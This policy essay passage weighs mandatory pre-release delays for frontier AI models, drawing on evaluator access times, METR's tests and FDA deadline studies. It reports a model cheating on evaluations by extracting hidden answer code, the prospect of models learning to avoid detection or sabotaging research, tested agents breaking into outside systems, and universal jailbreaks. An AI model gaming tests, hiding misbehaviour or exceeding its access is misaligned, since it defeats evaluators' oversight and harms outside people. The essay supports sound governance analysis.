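A wait of 21, 30 or 45 days would give many outside testers more time than they get now. Some get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access has rarely come more than a few weeks before launch. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

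Even those figures may overstate the time spent testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published access times and warned that an evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch may test it for less than seven days. The version evaluators test can also differ from the one the public gets.

### What testers find in a few weeks

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR judged whether the model, or a slightly improved successor, could be dangerous through its ability to act on its own. It did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The four-week evaluation therefore covered only part of what a legislature would want to know.

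In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with better access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

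| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust, but it still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Another month with the same tasks would probably not have helped much, because METR needed better tasks. Other models and evaluators have the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

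METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one way, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't distinguish between these possibilities, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

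OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

How much testers can do in 45 days depends on the test. They can run a prepared set of tasks within days or weeks. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out, one day longer than the 21-day window in Warner's earlier bill. Getting past safeguards takes longer as they improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. At that ratio, a ten-minute attack would take just under seven hours, and a one-day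 attack would take 40 days, which fits within 45 days but not 21.

Other questions take longer to answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR published it on 19 May, 92 days after that period began. A 45-day wait is probably long enough to run existing tests, fix a fault and retest, but not to develop a new kind of test.

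A delay also doesn't help evaluators who can't get the model. In April the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and security experts cited them widely. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to give the institute their new models (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A mandatory delay would therefore have to require developers to give evaluators access from the first day.

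The US government's AI testing is hard to judge from outside. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined in November to produce key documents about it.

### Problems that appear after launch

In June 2026 Anthropic announced two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted use. Fable had new safeguards, and some customers had tried it before launch. The government's June withdrawal order came three days after Fable's release, because someone had reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that experts who care enough can jailbreak anything, so the seriousness of the fault is debatable, but people had already begun to rely on the model when the order came.

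Other safeguards have failed too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. One of its authors also tested four frontier models with combinations of simple, public techniques. In two of the models, he or she found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. AI Frontiers argues for extensive testing before and after release.

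Testers miss things because they spend far fewer hours using a model than the public does after release. Ten people working eight hours a day for 45 days put in 3,600 hours. If a million people each use a new model for an hour on its first day, they put in a million hours. AI systems that look for jailbreaks could narrow the gap, but testing during a delay will be best at catching faults that somebody already knows how to look for.

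Testing can also cause harm. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety tests. On 28 July, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents under test, with open internet access and some safety filters off, had acted against real people and organisations. A longer delay gives such tests more time to find faults but also to go wrong, so the law should set rules for containing the tests.

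### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on most applications by a target date. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and priority ones within six. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

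Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) whether the target dates led to worse decisions. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label.

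The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, said the agency's records had missed "a whole bunch" themselves, and published the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results:

| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
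| First version | 14% with a severe problem | 3% |
| Corrected version | 15% | 5% |

The corrected figures cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 88 of them near a deadline and 226 at other times. About 13 in the first group and 11 in the second were problem drugs. A simple calculation puts the true gap between the two groups' rates at 2 to 18 percentage points. If four of the 13 were misclassified, the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

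The argument continued. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions pile up before deadlines and that the drugs involved have more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, answered that this analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. (Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal in 2008.)

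Difficulty is a plausible confounder, because reviewers may settle easy cases early and leave the doubtful drugs until the deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by looking at dates that have little to do with any particular drug. Approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved then are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. They attribute this pattern to regulators trying to finish pending work. Their findings make it more likely that hurry itself makes approvals less safe, though the size of Carpenter's estimate remains doubtful.

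The drug evidence is most relevant to the framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, because its CAISI deadline sets a maximum wait, as an FDA deadline does. If CAISI ran out of time, Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would prefer a limited extension over automatic permission.

The evidence for a minimum wait is only indirect. Carpenter himself cautioned that no single case shows two more months of review would have made the difference, and he preferred hiring more reviewers.

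### Harmless models wait too

The most obvious drawback of a fixed delay is that it holds back every covered model in order to catch a few faulty ones. Suppose developers finish 20 models a year and would otherwise release each after 10 days of tests. A 45-day minimum adds 35 days to each, or 700 days a year in total, during which the public has to use older models. If one model in 20 has a serious fault, and the extra time lets testers catch half of these faults, they catch one every two years, or one for every 1,400 days of added delay.

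That delay could be justified if the fault would have helped criminals shut down hospitals, but excessive if it would have produced some embarrassing answers. If testers catch only one serious fault in ten, the delay per fault caught rises to 7,000 days. Nobody has measured how often testers catch serious faults, which leaves a large gap in the case for a delay.

Some of the delayed models would have helped defenders, but a law can give defenders early access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and a public model of the same class in June. This gave those organisations a head start of about two months, which smaller hospitals and foreign governments mostly did not get.

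An early-access rule also needs limits on who may use the model and for what. If developer A could count its 50 biggest customers as defenders, giving them access would effectively be a product launch, and developer B would face the same pressure to race as before.

### Theft, start-ups and doing the minimum

A thief could steal a model's weights any time after training ends, with or without the law, but the delay gives the thief more time to do it before the public can use the model. If A releases a model as a service on day 10 and someone steals it on day 12, the thief has an unguarded copy of something the public can already use. If A has to wait until day 45, the same theft gives the thief 33 days with a model that few defenders have seen. If the chance of theft is one in a thousand each day, the chance of a theft during the extra 35 days is about 3.4%.

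Developers can use the wait to improve their security, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for pausing training in November. A law could also have testers work on the developer's own computers. Under S.5061, a copy of the weights would instead go to the NSA, where it could also be stolen.

Delays burden start-ups more than established companies, as the earlier example of $60 million in spending before a first sale showed. Khan describes testing requirements as a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it tries to reach the frontier. Free tests would help, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments. But start-ups would still have to pay salaries during a 45-day delay. Exempting small firms would let them release their models first, so it would be better to allow early release of harmless models from any developer.

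A legal minimum might also become the most that anyone does. Suppose three developers now test for 10, 30 and 90 days, an average of 43. A 45-day minimum would raise the average to 60 if the most careful developer kept testing for 90 days. If that developer decided 45 days was enough, the average would be 45, less than two days longer than before. This could be more dangerous than having no minimum if that developer had the model that most needed a long review. To prevent this, someone at the company has to be able to delay a release beyond the legal minimum.

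### Using the model while the public waits

The law makes everyone outside the developer wait another 35 days for its new model. The developer can use the model internally during the wait, as it would have done without the law, so its own research goes no faster. Its advantage from early access grows mainly over customers, academics and governments, because rivals have unreleased models of their own.

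This advantage is probably already large. METR (2026) reports that AI agents did significant engineering work at the companies in its risk assessment. For misalignment, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a check on one model at release. A model that tries to sabotage its developer's research can do so on the first day of the release delay.

The AI Futures Project suggests regulating what companies do internally instead. Under one of its proposals, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could then use up to 5,000 of them for that purpose, compared with 50,000 for a racing lab in Gan's model.

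The obvious way for companies to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code from their safety computing. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since either would let computing meant for customers contribute to research. Auditors inside the companies would check that they followed these rules.

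Researchers may avoid using the company's best secret methods in experiments that will be published. The project would start the safety share at around 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. A start-up with few customers wouldn't have enough requests to fill the 70% of its chips reserved for customers and would have to leave some idle, while a company with twice as many chips as its rival would still have twice as many for research.

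Another proposal would allow only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to help with AI research. This is a much stronger version of Amodei's 60 to 90 days. Combined with a 45-day release delay, it would put a new model on sale about 225 days before its developer could use it for research, reversing the usual order. The public would have time to notice problems before the model could influence its successor.

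The rule would also barely slow developers if AI doesn't speed up research much, so sceptics might accept it. But auditors would have to decide what counts as research, and exceptions for safety work would make it easier for companies to cheat. A foreign laboratory could also buy access on day 45 and use the model for research before its developer was allowed to.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on risk, if regulators could make it work. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance in about 17 months. The project admits that this is enormous, though it is well below the 75% at full speed.

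Unlike a delay or a limit on chips, a ceiling rewards safer designs as well as slower work. But it depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for low estimates. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The project notes that limits on computing power are harder to abuse this way because they apply to every company equally, an advantage they share with a uniform delay.

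### A minimum, an early exit and a veto

A legislature could keep the release delay and fix some of its faults by combining three rules. Developers would have to wait 45 days after finishing a covered model before releasing it, and outside testers would have access to the model from the start of that period. If the testers found the model to be low-risk, the developer could release it after 10 days. A safety committee at each company could hold a model for longer than 45 days.

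| Part | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform minimum | The reward for cutting tests short | The wait may end before testers understand the model |
| Early exit | The cost of holding harmless models | Developers gain by making a model look harmless |
| Committee veto | Release of a dangerous model on day 45 | The company holds back alone from then on |

If the early exit lets 15 of the 20 models a year leave after 10 days, the law delays only the other five, and the total delay falls from 700 days to 175. That is 350 days of delay for each fault that testers catch, instead of 1,400. If one dangerous model in five also leaves early, the figure rises to about 440. The exit also gives developers a reason to build models that are easy to show to be safe, because they can release those models 35 days sooner.

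Classifying models by risk would be difficult, however. If the law counted a time horizon under 24 hours as low-risk, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed with an estimate of 11 hours and failed with one of 71 or 270, though all three came from the same evidence. By default, a model should wait the full 45 days when the testers disagree or run out of time. An overloaded agency then couldn't approve a model early without adequate review or delay it indefinitely. For busy periods, the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes a "holding tank" that sends some drugs for a second review before final approval, and regulators could also give some early exits a second review.

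The veto covers what the calendar can't, but competition still wears it down. Take the committee from the earlier example, whose hold would prevent 3 units of harm. Suppose its company loses 0.05 units of position for each day that a rival is selling a comparable model and it isn't. The committee will then hold for up to 60 days after the rival's release. If A and B finish on the same day and B tests for 10, this gives:

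| | B releases | A's committee holds until at most | Cost to A of a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Day 10 | Day 70 | 4 units |
| 45-day minimum | Day 45 | Day 105 | 2.25 units |

Under the law, the committee can complete a 90-day review it would otherwise have cut short. A would lose 3.75 units in a 120-day review, so the committee would still cut that one short. The law extends the longest review the committee can sustain by 35 days, the same amount it adds to B's schedule. After day 45, A loses as much each day as it did before the law when it delayed alone.

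If B's model qualifies for the early exit and A's doesn't, that cost starts on day 10. A's committee may still delay release for longer, because a low-risk rival would cause less of the harm that the hold is meant to prevent. If the rival's share of the harm were 20% instead of 70%, the hold would prevent 8 units of harm, and the committee could justify it until day 170, when B would have been selling to A's customers for 160 days.
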